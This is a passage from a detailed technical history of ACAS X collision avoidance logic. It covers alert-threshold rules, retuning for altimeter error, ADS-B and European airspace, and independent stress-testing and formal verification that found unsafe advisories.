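The plot also had "teeth" at the edges of the alerting region, about 600 ft above and below the aircraft and 20 seconds before closest approach. There the system issued TAs for some intruders but not for others closer in altitude. Lepird thought the teeth came from the spacing of the altitudes stored in the table.

### Replacing "and" with "or"

Lepird's fix was to turn a TA on if either condition held, instead of requiring both. The differential threshold would then trigger most TAs, and the "on" threshold would trigger those in the gap.

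An example with invented figures shows why new thresholds could not have done the same. An NMAC costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01.

| Situation | Cost of no advisory | Cost of cheapest advisory | Difference | TA wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | No |
| Intruder above, descending towards the aircraft | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Intruder straight ahead at the same altitude | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.012 | Yes |
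| Intruder that will probably level off | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.011 | No |

Under the original rule, the "on" threshold must be below 0.011 to give a TA for the descending intruder, and the differential must be above 0.012 to give one for the intruder straight ahead. Any pair of thresholds that meets both requirements also gives a nuisance TA for the intruder that will probably level off. If the two conditions are joined with "or", the developers can set the differential to 0.005 and the "on" threshold to 0.015. The descending intruder then meets the differential condition, the intruder straight ahead meets the "on" condition, and the other two situations meet neither.

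A badly set parameter is easier to correct than a rule with the wrong form, because a search can find a value that gives acceptable behaviour. For example, Smith's vertical conflict definition was badly set at zero, but 90 ft worked well. If the rule has the wrong form, every setting fails, so a better search doesn't help. The hand-tuning team had met a similar problem when it had to add a cost for changes of vertical rate.

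The new rule filled the gap and unexpectedly removed the teeth. An "or" rule can never give fewer TAs than an "and" rule with the same thresholds, so reducing TAs required new thresholds. Lepird ran NSGA-II again and found settings that gave fewer TAs and fewer surprise RAs than TCAS. FAA experts chose a setting from the new Pareto front, and Lepird then adjusted its "off" threshold by hand.

| | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
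|---|---|---|---|
| TAs | 1,224 | 1,056 | −14% |
| Surprise RAs | 13 | 13 | 0% |
| Interrupted TAs | 31 | 11 | −65% |
| Average TA duration | 24.3 s | 22.9 s | −6% |

ACAS X only matched TCAS on the number of surprise RAs, though Lepird calls the result an improvement across the board. If ACAS X issued fewer RAs than TCAS in these encounters, as it had in earlier tests, a larger share of its RAs were surprises. The counts are small, so either system could easily have fewer surprise RAs in another set of encounters.

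With both systems, most RAs came 10 to 20 seconds after the TA, which the FAA experts considered ideal. ACAS X had fewer very long intervals between the two, after which a pilot may have forgotten the TA.

The FAA experts still planned to review the TAs encounter by encounter. The search had tried to minimise the number of TAs, except those that prevented a surprise RA, but pilots may want some TAs even when no RA follows.

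Lepird also suggested learning the rule from data instead of writing it by hand. The developers would mark the six seconds before every simulated RA as moments that need a TA, and train a model to recognise those moments from the costs. They could then retrain it whenever the RA costs changed. Early attempts showed this was feasible, but he considered the results too experimental to publish.

### Late TAs in the later standard

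Late TAs remained a weakness of ACAS Xa in some encounters. In its 2022 validation, EUROCONTROL counted RAs that came too soon after a TA or without one:

| | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change | Change in all RAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, less than 6 s of warning | 187 | 66 | −65% | −69% |
| One aircraft equipped, less than 5 s of warning | 71 | 104 | +46% | About −40% |

When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, late TAs fell roughly in proportion to RAs, so an RA was about as likely as before to come with too little warning. When the intruder had no system, late TAs became more common even though RAs became rarer, and each RA was about two and a half times as likely as a TCAS RA to come without a timely TA. EUROCONTROL recommended stating in pilot training material that a timely TA does not always precede an RA.

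### The 40-second limit

The new rule also could not prevent surprise RAs caused by the logic table's 40-second limit. The table covered only the last 40 seconds before closest approach, and the system could not issue a TA without the table's costs. An RA issued 35 seconds before closest approach would therefore have at most five seconds of warning, whatever the thresholds. TCAS can give more warning because it can nominally issue TAs up to 48 seconds before closest approach.

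Extending the table to 60 seconds would have increased its size and computation time by 50%. Lepird pointed out that the TA rule needs only two costs for each state, the cost of giving no advisory and the cost of the next-best action. Storing only those two for the additional 20 seconds would enlarge the table by just 6.25% but make the software more complicated. Either extension might have required different hardware on the aircraft and greatly increased the cost of the programme. The developers planned to study whether the benefit would justify the expense.

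It is unclear whether the table was later extended. According to EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide, ACAS Xa still issues a TA when the costs are moving towards an RA, using dedicated thresholds. The guide describes the quantities in the table but does not give its time limit. It also reports that, in simulations of recorded US traffic, the average timing of ACAS Xa's alerts was within three seconds of TCAS's. A 40-second limit would affect only the earliest TAs, so this average could hold with or without one.

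## Retuning for altimeter error, satellite surveillance and European airspace

In August 2013, the FAA flight-tested a prototype using Run 9, the last version from the hand-tuning campaign. The prototype flew through more than 120 encounter scenarios, using TCAS sensors and costs suited to American traffic. By the time the first standard for ACAS Xa appeared in October 2018, the developers had reached Run 15. Between these versions, they had to account for altimeters that consistently read too high or too low, positions that aircraft broadcast from satellite navigation, and European traffic, where some of Run 9's largest gains mattered little.

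### Alert counts for Runs 9, 11 and 12

In June 2014 Castle presented the number of encounters in which each version gave an alert:

| Version | What was new | Encounters with an alert | Share of the TCAS figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.1 | | 140,265 | 100% |
| Run 9 | Version for the 2013 flight test | 98,546 | 70% |
| Run 11 | First tuning for altimeter bias | 118,576 | 85% |
| Run 12, active surveillance | First tuning for ADS-B | 94,035 | 67% |
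| Run 12, ADS-B | First tuning for ADS-B | 86,115 | 61% |

Castle confirmed in Rosenkrans's article that Run 12 was the first attempt to tune with ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their own position. By elimination, Run 11 was the first version tuned for altimeter bias.

Run 9's reduction is smaller here than in the 2013 results because Castle also counted parallel approaches, formation flights and military traffic, in which aircraft often fly close together on purpose. The counts are more useful for comparing runs than for predicting what an airline would notice.

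Run 11 alerted in about 20,000 more encounters than Run 9, losing nearly half of Run 9's reduction in alerts relative to TCAS. An allowance for altimeter error would be expected to increase alerts, but the chart leaves out Run 10, so other changes may also have contributed.

### Why altimeter error raises the number of alerts

Both TCAS and ACAS Xa work with pressure altitude, which an aircraft derives from the air pressure outside. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)*, model the reading as

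*measured altitude = true altitude + bias + jitter.*

The jitter comes from the pressure sensor and from rounding, and it changes from second to second. The bias comes mainly from the position and condition of the aircraft's pressure ports, and it stays the same throughout an encounter. A tracker can smooth out much of the jitter by combining successive readings, but this doesn't remove the bias. Waiting a few seconds therefore doesn't show whether the altimeters are wrong, although it often shows whether an intruder will level off.

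Suppose that two aircraft will certainly meet horizontally, that this is the last chance to act, and that an advisory would remove all the risk. Suppose also, with invented figures, that an NMAC costs 1, an alert costs 0.01, and the difference between the two altimeter biases follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 70 ft.

| Measured vertical separation | NMAC risk if the altimeters are exact | NMAC risk with bias | Best action if exact | Best action with bias |
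|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ft | 100% | 75% | Alert | Alert |
| 200 ft | 0% | 7.7% | None | Alert |
| 250 ft | 0% | 1.6% | None | Alert |
| 300 ft | 0% | 0.2% | None | None |

Logic that assumes the altimeters are accurate stops alerting at a measured separation of 100 ft, while logic that allows for the bias keeps alerting to about 260 ft. Allowing for the bias adds alerts outside the NMAC region. It removes none inside, because even a 75% risk of an NMAC has an expected cost far above that of an alert. The real logic already alerts beyond 100 ft to allow for unexpected manoeuvres, and the bias adds to that margin.

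The estimated risk also depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution. According to Stroeve and colleagues, ICAO's standard for testing collision avoidance logic uses larger altimeter errors than the equipment standards for TCAS and ACAS Xa. It also keeps each error constant for the whole encounter and draws it from a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. In the example, a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation would raise the risk at 300 ft from 0.2% to 0.9%, almost enough for an alert.

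Castle does not describe how the developers built the bias into Run 11. The logic table has no obvious place for it, because none of the five quantities in a state represents altimeter error. The simplest method would have been to add the bias to the simulated encounters. Versions with too little vertical margin would then have had more NMACs, and the developers could have responded by lowering the alert cost or enlarging the vertical conflict definition. If they did this, Run 9's alert count was low partly because its tuning underestimated altimeter error.

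### Tuning with satellite positions

TCAS uses active surveillance. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and bearing from the replies. With ADS-B, an aircraft finds its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it, so other aircraft can locate it without interrogating it. ACAS Xa can use either source and selects the more accurate one.

With ADS-B, Run 12 alerted in 8% fewer encounters than with active surveillance. The better horizontal positions probably let the logic identify more encounters in which the aircraft would miss each other sideways. Satellite positions do not correct altimeter error, because the logic still compares pressure altitudes.

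From Run 11 to Run 12, the number of encounters with an alert fell by about 32,500 with ADS-B and by about 24,500 with active surveillance alone. About three quarters of the reduction must therefore have come from changes other than the use of ADS-B data, such as different costs.

Castle put the probability of an NMAC at about 40% to 60% of the TCAS figure. The same article mentions simulations in which ACAS X was 10 to 20 times better than TCAS at avoiding NMACs, which is hard to reconcile with that range. When both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, Run 12 was safer than both Run 11 and TCAS. When the intruder had none, Castle's slide lists an advantage only over TCAS, so removing some of the alerts in Run 12 may have reduced safety slightly in those encounters. They matter most for the total risk. The scales of his charts run to 8 NMACs per million encounters when both aircraft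 have a system, and to 100 or 150 when only one does.

The benefit of ADS-B also depends on how well the on-board tracker estimates its own accuracy. SESAR tested the surveillance module in five simulations of Runs 13 to 15. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (2015) also planned to track real traffic near Toulouse airport from a rooftop antenna. It reports that in Run 15.3 the tracked values were more accurate than the raw surveillance data, but the trackers were still overconfident, placing the intruder in too small an area. It did not consider this a problem for the whole system, because the developers had tuned the threat logic to take the trackers' accuracy into account.

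Lowering the alert cost can compensate for a tracker that understates altitude error. Suppose the true standard deviation of the error is 70 ft, but the tracker reports 50 ft. At a measured separation of 240 ft, the logic calculates an NMAC risk of 0.26%, while the real risk is 2.3%. With an alert cost of 0.01, the logic does not alert when it should. Lowering the cost to 0.002 restores the alert. However, the lower cost suits only this tracker, and a better one would produce needless alerts until someone retuned the logic. One complaint about TCAS was that its rules depended on particular sensors, and choosing the cost this way brings back some of that dependence.

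### A search that ran all day and a review once a week

By 2014 the developers had combined Smith's kind of search with the expert comparisons that Lepird describes. Castle calls the result supervised optimisation. It had an inner and an outer cycle:

1. A surrogate model takes about five seconds to propose new values for the design parameters.
2. Dynamic programming computes the logic table in about five minutes.
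3. A simulation of about 20 minutes measures the performance of the new logic, and the result goes back to the surrogate model.
4. Once a week, analysts look at the best candidates in an interactive viewer, together with results on operational suitability and from flight tests. They state which candidates they prefer, and the program changes the objective of the search to match.

Castle estimates that the whole inner cycle takes about 20 minutes. At that speed, a computer running day and night could test about 500 settings between two reviews. One chart on his slide compares Run 11 and TCAS with six candidates numbered as high as 283. The hand-tuning campaign had taken fifteen months to produce nine versions.

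The search did not vary only costs. Castle divides the possible changes to ACAS X into three kinds, and the parameters on his slide belong to the first two:

| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Aircraft model, used to compute the table | Random acceleration of the aircraft |
| Offline costs, used to compute the table | Costs of a reversal, a strengthening and a change of vertical rate |
| Online costs and parameters, applied in flight | Altitude below which the system gives no advisories |

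Increasing the random acceleration in the model has an effect like that of altimeter bias. The intruder could end up at a wider range of altitudes, so the logic calculates some risk in more encounters. A developer who wants more caution can change either the model or the alert cost, and the number of alerts alone would not show which had changed. The altitude limit has to be an online parameter because the table contains the difference in altitude between the aircraft but not their height above the ground.

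Public sources give little detail about individual runs. Neither Castle nor SESAR names the parameter that made Run 11 allow for altimeter bias, or the one that compensated for the overconfident trackers. The switch to ADS-B itself changes the possible states that the on-board computer looks up in the table, and their weights, rather than the costs or the aircraft model.

### One logic for two kinds of airspace

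According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2016), the SESAR project on collision avoidance first worked out better alert thresholds for TCAS and assessed their benefits. The standards groups did not support further improvements to TCAS, so the project turned to ACAS X, which the FAA was developing. It wrote European requirements and, in 2015, acceptability criteria for ACAS Xa. It also tested successive versions and sent the FAA a list of weaknesses.

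There was reason to doubt that the American results would hold in Europe. *ACAS X – the future of airborne collision avoidance* (2013), an article in EUROCONTROL's newsletter NETALERT, points out that many of the US encounters came from procedures that are rare or absent in Europe, such as approaches to closely spaced runways and a vertical separation of 500 ft between an aircraft flying by instruments and one flying by sight. Run 9 cut alerts in the 500 ft encounters by 67%. Those encounters produced about half of the US alerts, so the cut lowers the US total by about a third but barely changes the European total. In Europe, a large share of the advisories goes to aircraft that climb or descend fast before levelling off.

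Alerts are also more common at high altitude in Europe and at low altitude in the United States. Ken Carpenter, who chaired the EUROCAE working group on the standard, warned that this could make the objectives of the optimisation conflict. A separate European table would have avoided the conflict. Carpenter thought one was probably feasible, but he preferred a single international system because two versions would be very awkward to operate and certify. The developers therefore had to find one set of costs for both kinds of traffic.

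### How SESAR tested Runs 11 to 15

SESAR built its tests on statistical models of European radar data. The models can generate the equivalent of several years of traffic. To test safety, it used models of encounters in which the aircraft typically pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally, including one that generates only encounters like the one over Überlingen. To measure disturbance to air traffic control and pilots' confidence, it used a model with greater horizontal distances, since aircraft that pass safely can still set off an alert.

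The simulated pilots either gave exactly the response the system is designed for or showed the range of responses observed in service. The altimeter errors followed the ICAO model at lower altitudes. SESAR designed a separate model for the high-altitude band where airliners fly with a vertical separation of only 1,000 ft and must meet stricter altimetry requirements.

The programme consisted of 17 fast-time simulations and one real-time simulation with pilots, but no flight trials in Europe. In the real-time simulation, airline and test pilots received 12 advisories from Run 14 during a simulated flight from Paris to London and back. They found all of them satisfactory except one, which came too late.

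SESAR evaluated the full range of indicators only for Runs 11 and 12. For Runs 13 to 15, the versions closest to the standard, it could evaluate only some indicators because the FAA issued more sub-versions than SESAR had expected. The automated search had made new versions easier to produce but no easier for outsiders to check.

### European results for Run 15.4

The results for Run 15.4, the version that EASA would have to accept or reject, look very different from those that Holland and colleagues had published for Run 9:

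| Compared with TCAS | Run 9, US encounters | Run 15.4, European encounters |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs | 59% fewer | 16% fewer, if all aircraft have ACAS Xa |
| 1,000 ft level-offs | 71% fewer alerts | 90% improvement in single level-offs, but more alerts at vertical rates below 1,500 ft/min |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer | More |
| Strengthenings | 6% more | More |
| Complex sequences | 98% fewer | More |
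| Reversals | 65% fewer | Three in one encounter possible |

The two columns differ in traffic, simulation and version, so comparing them does not show how much of the change came from retuning. The European tests of the threat logic assumed perfect knowledge of the intruder's position and used only active surveillance, so the 16% includes no benefit from ADS-B. EUROCONTROL's later *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* puts the safety benefit of a revised version at 16% to 24%, depending on whether the intruders broadcast ADS-B.

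The average also hides cases in which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS. Teunissen (2019) notes in *SESAR Solution PJ.11-A1* that the 16% comes from one encounter model and that en-route traffic saw no benefit. In some altitude layers, there were more NMACs when an aircraft with ACAS Xa met one with TCAS. This is a serious drawback because airlines would introduce ACAS Xa over decades. Above 13,500 ft, Run 15.4 was about 1% worse than TCAS against intruders without a collision avoidance system. SESAR traced this to head-on encounters in which the intruder crossed the other aircraft's level at more than 4,000 ft/min.

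The pattern of TCAS alerts partly explains the apparent contradiction in the level-off result. TCAS alerts mostly when an aircraft approaches its level fast, so ACAS Xa had many of those alerts to remove. TCAS gives fewer alerts at low vertical rates, where ACAS Xa added some. Very close encounters in which the system never ordered a change of vertical rate were twice as common with ACAS Xa as with TCAS.

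Some European objections concern behaviour that had counted as a success in the United States. Run 9 almost never weakened an advisory, which seemed harmless because it usually began with a mild one. SESAR found that the lack of weakening led to large departures from the planned altitude, and asked whether these might bring a third aircraft into conflict. Run 9 also gave no alert when two level aircraft passed 500 ft apart, as the American developers wanted. SESAR listed the lack of preventive advisories here as a concern. Where pilots seldom use a separation of 500 ft on purpose, two aircraft that close are more likely to be there by mistake. No single alert cost can satisfy both sides, because the geometry is the same whether or not the separation is intended.

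The triple reversals are harder to explain, because the hand-tuning team had put an infinite cost on any further reversal after the first. Either the developers later relaxed that ban, or it never covered some cases, such as reversals forced by a message from the other aircraft. SESAR expected pilots to find such sequences stressful and thought they might not follow them.

It drew the same conclusion from the additional crossings and strengthenings: the benefits of ACAS Xa depend more on pilots following advisories exactly than the benefits of TCAS do. But in a study of recorded advisories cited by Stroeve and colleagues, the overall probability of a pilot response was only 0.56. One of the two strongest influences on that probability was whether the advisory required a vertical rate opposite to the aircraft's current one.

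SESAR's 2015 criteria proposed a threshold for each indicator. In its summary of the results, SESAR described these findings as areas of concern but did not state whether they met the thresholds. SESAR forwarded the findings to the FAA and left the decision on acceptability to EASA.

SESAR completed its validation report in July 2019, nine months after the standard was published, so its last findings could influence only a later version. Teunissen estimated that equipping Europe would cost €225 million to €392 million if only new aircraft received ACAS Xa, and €883 million to €1,382 million if regulators required it on existing aircraft too. She wrote that costs this large called for clear evidence of a safety benefit, which SESAR hoped to get from another round of tests at the end of 2019. EASA did not propose rules for using ACAS Xa in European airspace until 2024, in *Implementation of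 the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment*.

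## Problems found by independent tests and later changes to the logic

The developers and SESAR counted outcomes over large sets of simulated encounters. A rare fault hardly affects such totals, so other groups looked for individual situations in which ACAS X fails. Two groups tested prototypes and passed their findings to the developers. These groups were only partly independent, because the FAA's TCAS programme office helped pay for the work, and Kochenderfer and Owen, who had worked on the logic, co-wrote one of the studies. Researchers in the Netherlands later tested ACAS Xa with the altimeter errors and pilot delays that most earlier simulations had simplified.

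### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a program, first applied to ACAS X in 2015, that searches for the most likely way to reach an NMAC. In their simulation, chance decides how the pilots fly, apart from their response to an advisory. The program controls this by choosing the seed of the random number generator at every step, and it scores each simulated encounter:

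*score = sum of the log-likelihoods of all the steps + R if there is an NMAC, or − d if there is none.*

R is a fixed reward, and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance term guides the search towards closer encounters, and the likelihoods steer it away from manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. The program runs more simulations from openings that have scored well. It doesn't need to know how the logic works inside, so Lee and colleagues could run it on compiled prototypes from the FAA.

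The researchers first tested Run 13 from 100 two-aircraft starting positions, with perfect sensors and the usual pilot delays of five and three seconds. The program found an NMAC from 18 of them, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The researchers chose positions likely to lead to an NMAC, and the program then looked for the worst continuation, so 18 in 100 is not a risk ratio.

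Most of these NMACs had several causes and cannot be attributed to a single cost or model. In one encounter, two aircraft turn towards each other, and one of them changes its vertical rate twice just before it receives a climb advisory. The aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before its pilot responds, so the pilot starts to climb from below the intruder. ACAS X reverses the advisory too late to prevent the NMAC.

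In other cases, two level aircraft are about to pass safely when one suddenly climbs or descends towards the other. Lee and colleagues point out that the designers could tune ACAS X to intervene before such a manoeuvre, but it would then issue more alerts, including many that the hand-tuning team had worked to remove for aircraft passing 500 ft apart. Traffic alerts, which the simulation left out, should make such manoeuvres rarer.

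Tests with three aircraft found a fault outside the costs for single encounters. The aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre, and the program found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting positions. In several of them, all three aircraft received the same multi-threat advisory and flew at the same vertical rate, so they gained no separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft can receive one message against climbing and another against descending. Normally only one aircraft receives both, and it stays level while the others go around it, but in these cases all three received both. The developers replied that they knew of the problem, which TCAS shares, and that both development teams were working on it.

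### Late alerts at high vertical rates

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to search for encounters in which only one of them fails. They tested Run 15 from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best-scoring paths from each, then repeated the search with the roles of the two systems reversed.

| | NMAC with ACAS X only | NMAC with TCAS only |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 28 | 39 |
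| Starting positions | 10 | 22 |

Comparing starting positions is fairer, because paths from the same start tend to be similar. The counts agree with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X is safer. Lee and colleagues report that in Lincoln Laboratory's tests, the same version had between 17% and 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS, depending on the encounter set, as well as 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals.

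The failures of ACAS X show where it had become weaker. In one encounter, both aircraft are flying towards each other's altitude at more than 4,200 ft/min. ACAS X tells both to level off, but they cross before the pilots can comply. It then strengthens the advisory in the same direction, which brings the aircraft back together. With TCAS, the same encounter produces no advisory and no NMAC, so ACAS X induced the NMAC. In another encounter, one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 4,800 ft/min. ACAS X fails to prevent an NMAC, while TCAS prevents it by alerting both crews earlier.

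Lee and colleagues attribute such failures partly to ACAS X's later alerts, which also reduce unnecessary alerts. The alert cost controls this trade-off. SESAR had already found the same weakness at high vertical rates in Run 15.4, using a different method.

The researchers judge all these encounters to be very rare and leave the trade-off to the designers. The second example has a much higher likelihood under the encounter model than any other in the study. But that likelihood covers only what happens after the start, and does not include how often aircraft get into the starting position.

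### Checking every point in the table

Searches like these can find faults, but Katz and colleagues note that stress testing cannot guarantee that none remain because it does not cover every scenario. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore compared every stored point in the Run 13 logic table with a mathematical definition of safe advice.

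Take a climb advisory. If the pilot responds only as firmly as required, the aircraft's change in altitude after t seconds is

*h(t) = vt + ½at²,*

where v is its vertical rate at the start and a is a quarter of g. Once it reaches the advised rate, it continues in a straight line. A pilot who responds more firmly will be higher. An intruder therefore cannot cause an NMAC if it is more than 100 ft below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues proved this, and similar conditions for the other advisories, with software that checks every step of a proof.

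Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues then looked up the table's advisory at each point. If that advisory failed the condition but another met it, they counted the point as a counterexample. They had already tried the method on Run 12 in an earlier paper, using only head-on encounters. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), they relaxed the condition so that a first advisory passed if a later one could still prevent the NMAC.

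| Test | Version | Points checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on encounters, no pilot delay | Run 12 | 4.5 million | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| Whole table, three-second delay | Run 13 | 649 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Whole table, later correction allowed | Run 13 | 649 billion | 32 to 899 million (at most 0.14%) |

The range in the last row comes from different assumptions about how quickly pilots respond and how hard they may accelerate. The percentages there are much lower than in the row above because most of the apparent faults were mild first advisories that ACAS X could still strengthen or reverse. The percentages are shares of table points, many of which describe situations that hardly ever occur, so they do not measure how often a crew would receive bad advice.

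However, some of the advice was plainly bad. In one counterexample, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and an intruder 1,200 ft above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s, so one will be directly above the other in about 22 seconds. With no advisory, the equipped aircraft would by then be about 1,000 ft above the intruder. Instead, ACAS X issues "Do not climb". If the pilot complies at once, the aircraft climbs another 155 ft before it levels off, while the intruder descends about 1,110 ft, and they pass with only 67 ft of vertical separation.

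Jeannin and colleagues reported in 2016 that a major cause of this counterexample was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. Changing the cost of an advisory would not have corrected the estimate, because the fault was in the model of the encounter. They wrote that the developers were improving the timing in response. At the time, according to the same paper, the developers had also found a similar "Do not climb" fault in their own simulations and were addressing it in a later version.

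### Putting the safe regions into the costs

Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to use the proved conditions in the logic itself:

1. Give every advisory outside its safe region a prohibitive cost when computing the table.
2. Check the chosen advisory during flight and replace it if necessary.
3. Add an online cost to advisories outside their safe regions.

The second method gives the strongest guarantee, but only while the aircraft behave as the proof assumes, and it needs an extra component on board. The third would fit the existing system most easily. The first and third would still require someone to choose the size of the cost.

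A ban based on the stricter condition would rule out many mild first advisories because they might need strengthening later. The logic would then have to start with climbs and descents more often, which the hand-tuning team had spent much of its effort preventing. The relaxed condition would interfere less, since far fewer points in the table fail it.

Jeannin and colleagues were discussing the proposals with the developers in 2015. They acknowledged that some counterexamples were deliberately left in ACAS X to avoid disturbing pilots too early. By 2017, the verification team had stopped trying to prove the whole table safe, because the developers were not going to remove every counterexample. The team instead looked for the regions where the logic was safe or dangerous.

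### Aircraft that stay close for too long

Another counterexample from Jeannin and colleagues pointed to a wider problem. Two aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically, and closing at only 90 ft/s. ACAS X advises the equipped aircraft, which is descending at 2,000 ft/min, to maintain its descent. The strongest advisory it can give later is 2,500 ft/min, hardly faster, and the aircraft will be within 500 ft of each other horizontally for about seven seconds. Advising "Do not descend" or a climb would have left a way to avoid a collision.

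Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, extended the method to pairs in which both aircraft manoeuvre. Their paper is about Run 15, although they call the version they tested a prototype. They checked 589,560 table points with ACAS X on both aircraft and the usual pilot delays. At 29,295 of these points, the advisory was neither provably safe nor certain to be correctable later, even though another advisory would have met at least one of these conditions. When they simulated these cases on the full system, 3,301 ended in an NMAC.

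In all 3,301 cases, the aircraft were closing horizontally at 10 to 200 ft/s. Two aircraft flying head-on at 250 knots each close at more than 800 ft/s and stay within 500 ft of each other for just over a second. At 100 ft/s, they can stay within that distance for ten seconds. An advisory that separates them at the start of that period can still let them come together before it ends.

Kouskoulas and colleagues attribute the pattern to a flawed assumption about how long aircraft can stay close horizontally. This explanation fits the vertical logic, which counts down the time until horizontal separation is lost but has no variable for how long the loss will last. The fault was again in the encounter model, so changing the costs could at best compensate for it. A similar problem had arisen with parallel approaches, where ACAS Xo had its own settings for slow closure, and the new tests showed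 that slow closure could make the ordinary logic fail too.

Kouskoulas and colleagues report that the developers were addressing the problem for the final system. The researchers also explain that it had been hard to say which unsafe points counted as defects because ACAS X had no precise set of requirements. A system can meet the informal goal of improving on TCAS on average and still give avoidable bad advice in particular situations.

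### Altimeter errors that change the advisory

The verification tests assumed perfect knowledge of the intruder's position or allowed only for a fixed margin of uncertainty. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* examines the effects of errors that occur during the encounter. Stroeve works at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which developed the simulation tool CAVEAT with EUROCONTROL and a software company. CAVEAT can draw new sensor errors and pilot responses for each run.

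The customary method leaves altimeter errors out of the simulation and adds them at the end:

*estimated vertical miss distance = miss distance simulated without errors + random altimeter error.*

This assumes that the errors do not affect the advisories, but Stroeve shows an encounter in which they do. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot follows advisories. Without errors, ACAS Xa first advises that pilot to maintain the descent, then reverses the advisory to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. In one run with errors, it advises a faster descent instead, and an NMAC follows.

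The usual method could not have predicted that NMAC. The combined altimeter error of the two aircraft has a standard deviation of about 76 ft, so reducing 1,376 ft to 100 ft would take an error of nearly 17 standard deviations. In the critical encounters with straight paths, the miss distances form two groups, one below 200 ft and the other around 1,300 ft for ACAS Xa and 1,000 ft for TCAS. The errors mostly determine which group an encounter falls into.

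Stroeve compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters at about 12,000 ft, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without a collision avoidance system. Both aircraft had the same system. The table gives the increase in the estimated probability of an NMAC when altimeter errors act during the simulation:

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
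| Changes of vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Part of the difference between the systems arises because the table gives the increases in NMACs as percentages. ACAS Xa had fewer NMACs than TCAS to begin with in the last three sets, so the same number of additional NMACs is a larger percentage. This does not explain the whole difference, because in encounters with changes of vertical rate, sensor errors also contributed more to the total risk with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. The sets are not weighted by how often such encounters occur, so none of these percentages applies directly to ordinary traffic.

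### Sensitivity to pilots

In most of Stroeve's encounters, pilot behaviour mattered more than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. It can also interact unexpectedly with the advisories. In one encounter, two turning, descending aircraft pass 659 ft apart vertically if both pilots respond in the standard way, and 450 ft apart if one does not respond. If that pilot responds slowly, there is an NMAC. ACAS Xa has by then issued a climb advisory to the other aircraft, and it changes the slow pilot's advisory from "Level off" to a descent just as the pilot begins to level off.

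*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (Van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, found that ACAS Xa depends more on its assumptions than TCAS does. Van Beek used CAVEAT to vary one condition at a time, with 10,000 runs for each setting that included random variation. ACAS Xa generally had the lower probability of an NMAC, but it was more sensitive to the same three conditions that affected TCAS most: how likely pilots are to respond to the first advisory, how long they take to act, and how large the altimeter bias is. Making one of these twice as bad roughly doubled the probability of an NMAC with ACAS Xa and generally had a smaller effect with TCAS.

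These results support SESAR's concern that ACAS Xa relies more on pilots following advisories exactly. Van Beek constructed the encounters by hand, so the results do not show how much of the safety benefit would disappear in service. Worsening all the settings for pilot delay together also produced fewer NMACs than worsening them separately, which remains unexplained.

The thesis does not trace the sensitivity to a particular cost. ACAS Xa's later and milder advisories may leave less margin for a slow response. If so, the sensitivity results from the costs that made alerts rarer. The simplified pilot model used in the optimisation may also contribute.

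### When the test model shapes the logic

Stroeve's main argument is that if the simulation used for tuning leaves out an effect, a version of the logic that handles it badly scores the same as one that handles it well, so the designers have no reason to prefer the better one. Over many rounds of tuning, they may even select the worse one, because a thinner safety margin allows fewer alerts and the simulation does not show the danger.

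An authority that approves the logic with the same simulation will miss the problem too. Stroeve therefore wants approval tests to use sufficiently different models of sensor errors and pilot behaviour, as well as different encounters. He compares this to machine learning, where developers keep the final test data separate from the training data. Smith had followed the same principle when he tested his settings on encounters outside the tuning set, but he kept the same kind of simulated pilot.

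The larger increases for ACAS Xa in the altimeter test may indicate such overtuning. Stroeve suggests, only as a possible explanation, that the developers tuned the costs in simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards, which made the logic less robust to errors during the encounter. TCAS can also be overtuned, but he thinks experts' understanding of its rules helps prevent excesses.

A direct test would be to retune ACAS Xa with the errors included in the simulation and see whether the difference shrinks. Outsiders cannot easily do this because the published standard defines 362 algorithms for tracking and threat resolution but leaves out the cost function and the decision model behind the table. RTCA, the US standards body, distributes the finished tables as data files, so an independent group can show that the advice is bad in some situation but usually cannot tell which cost is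 responsible.

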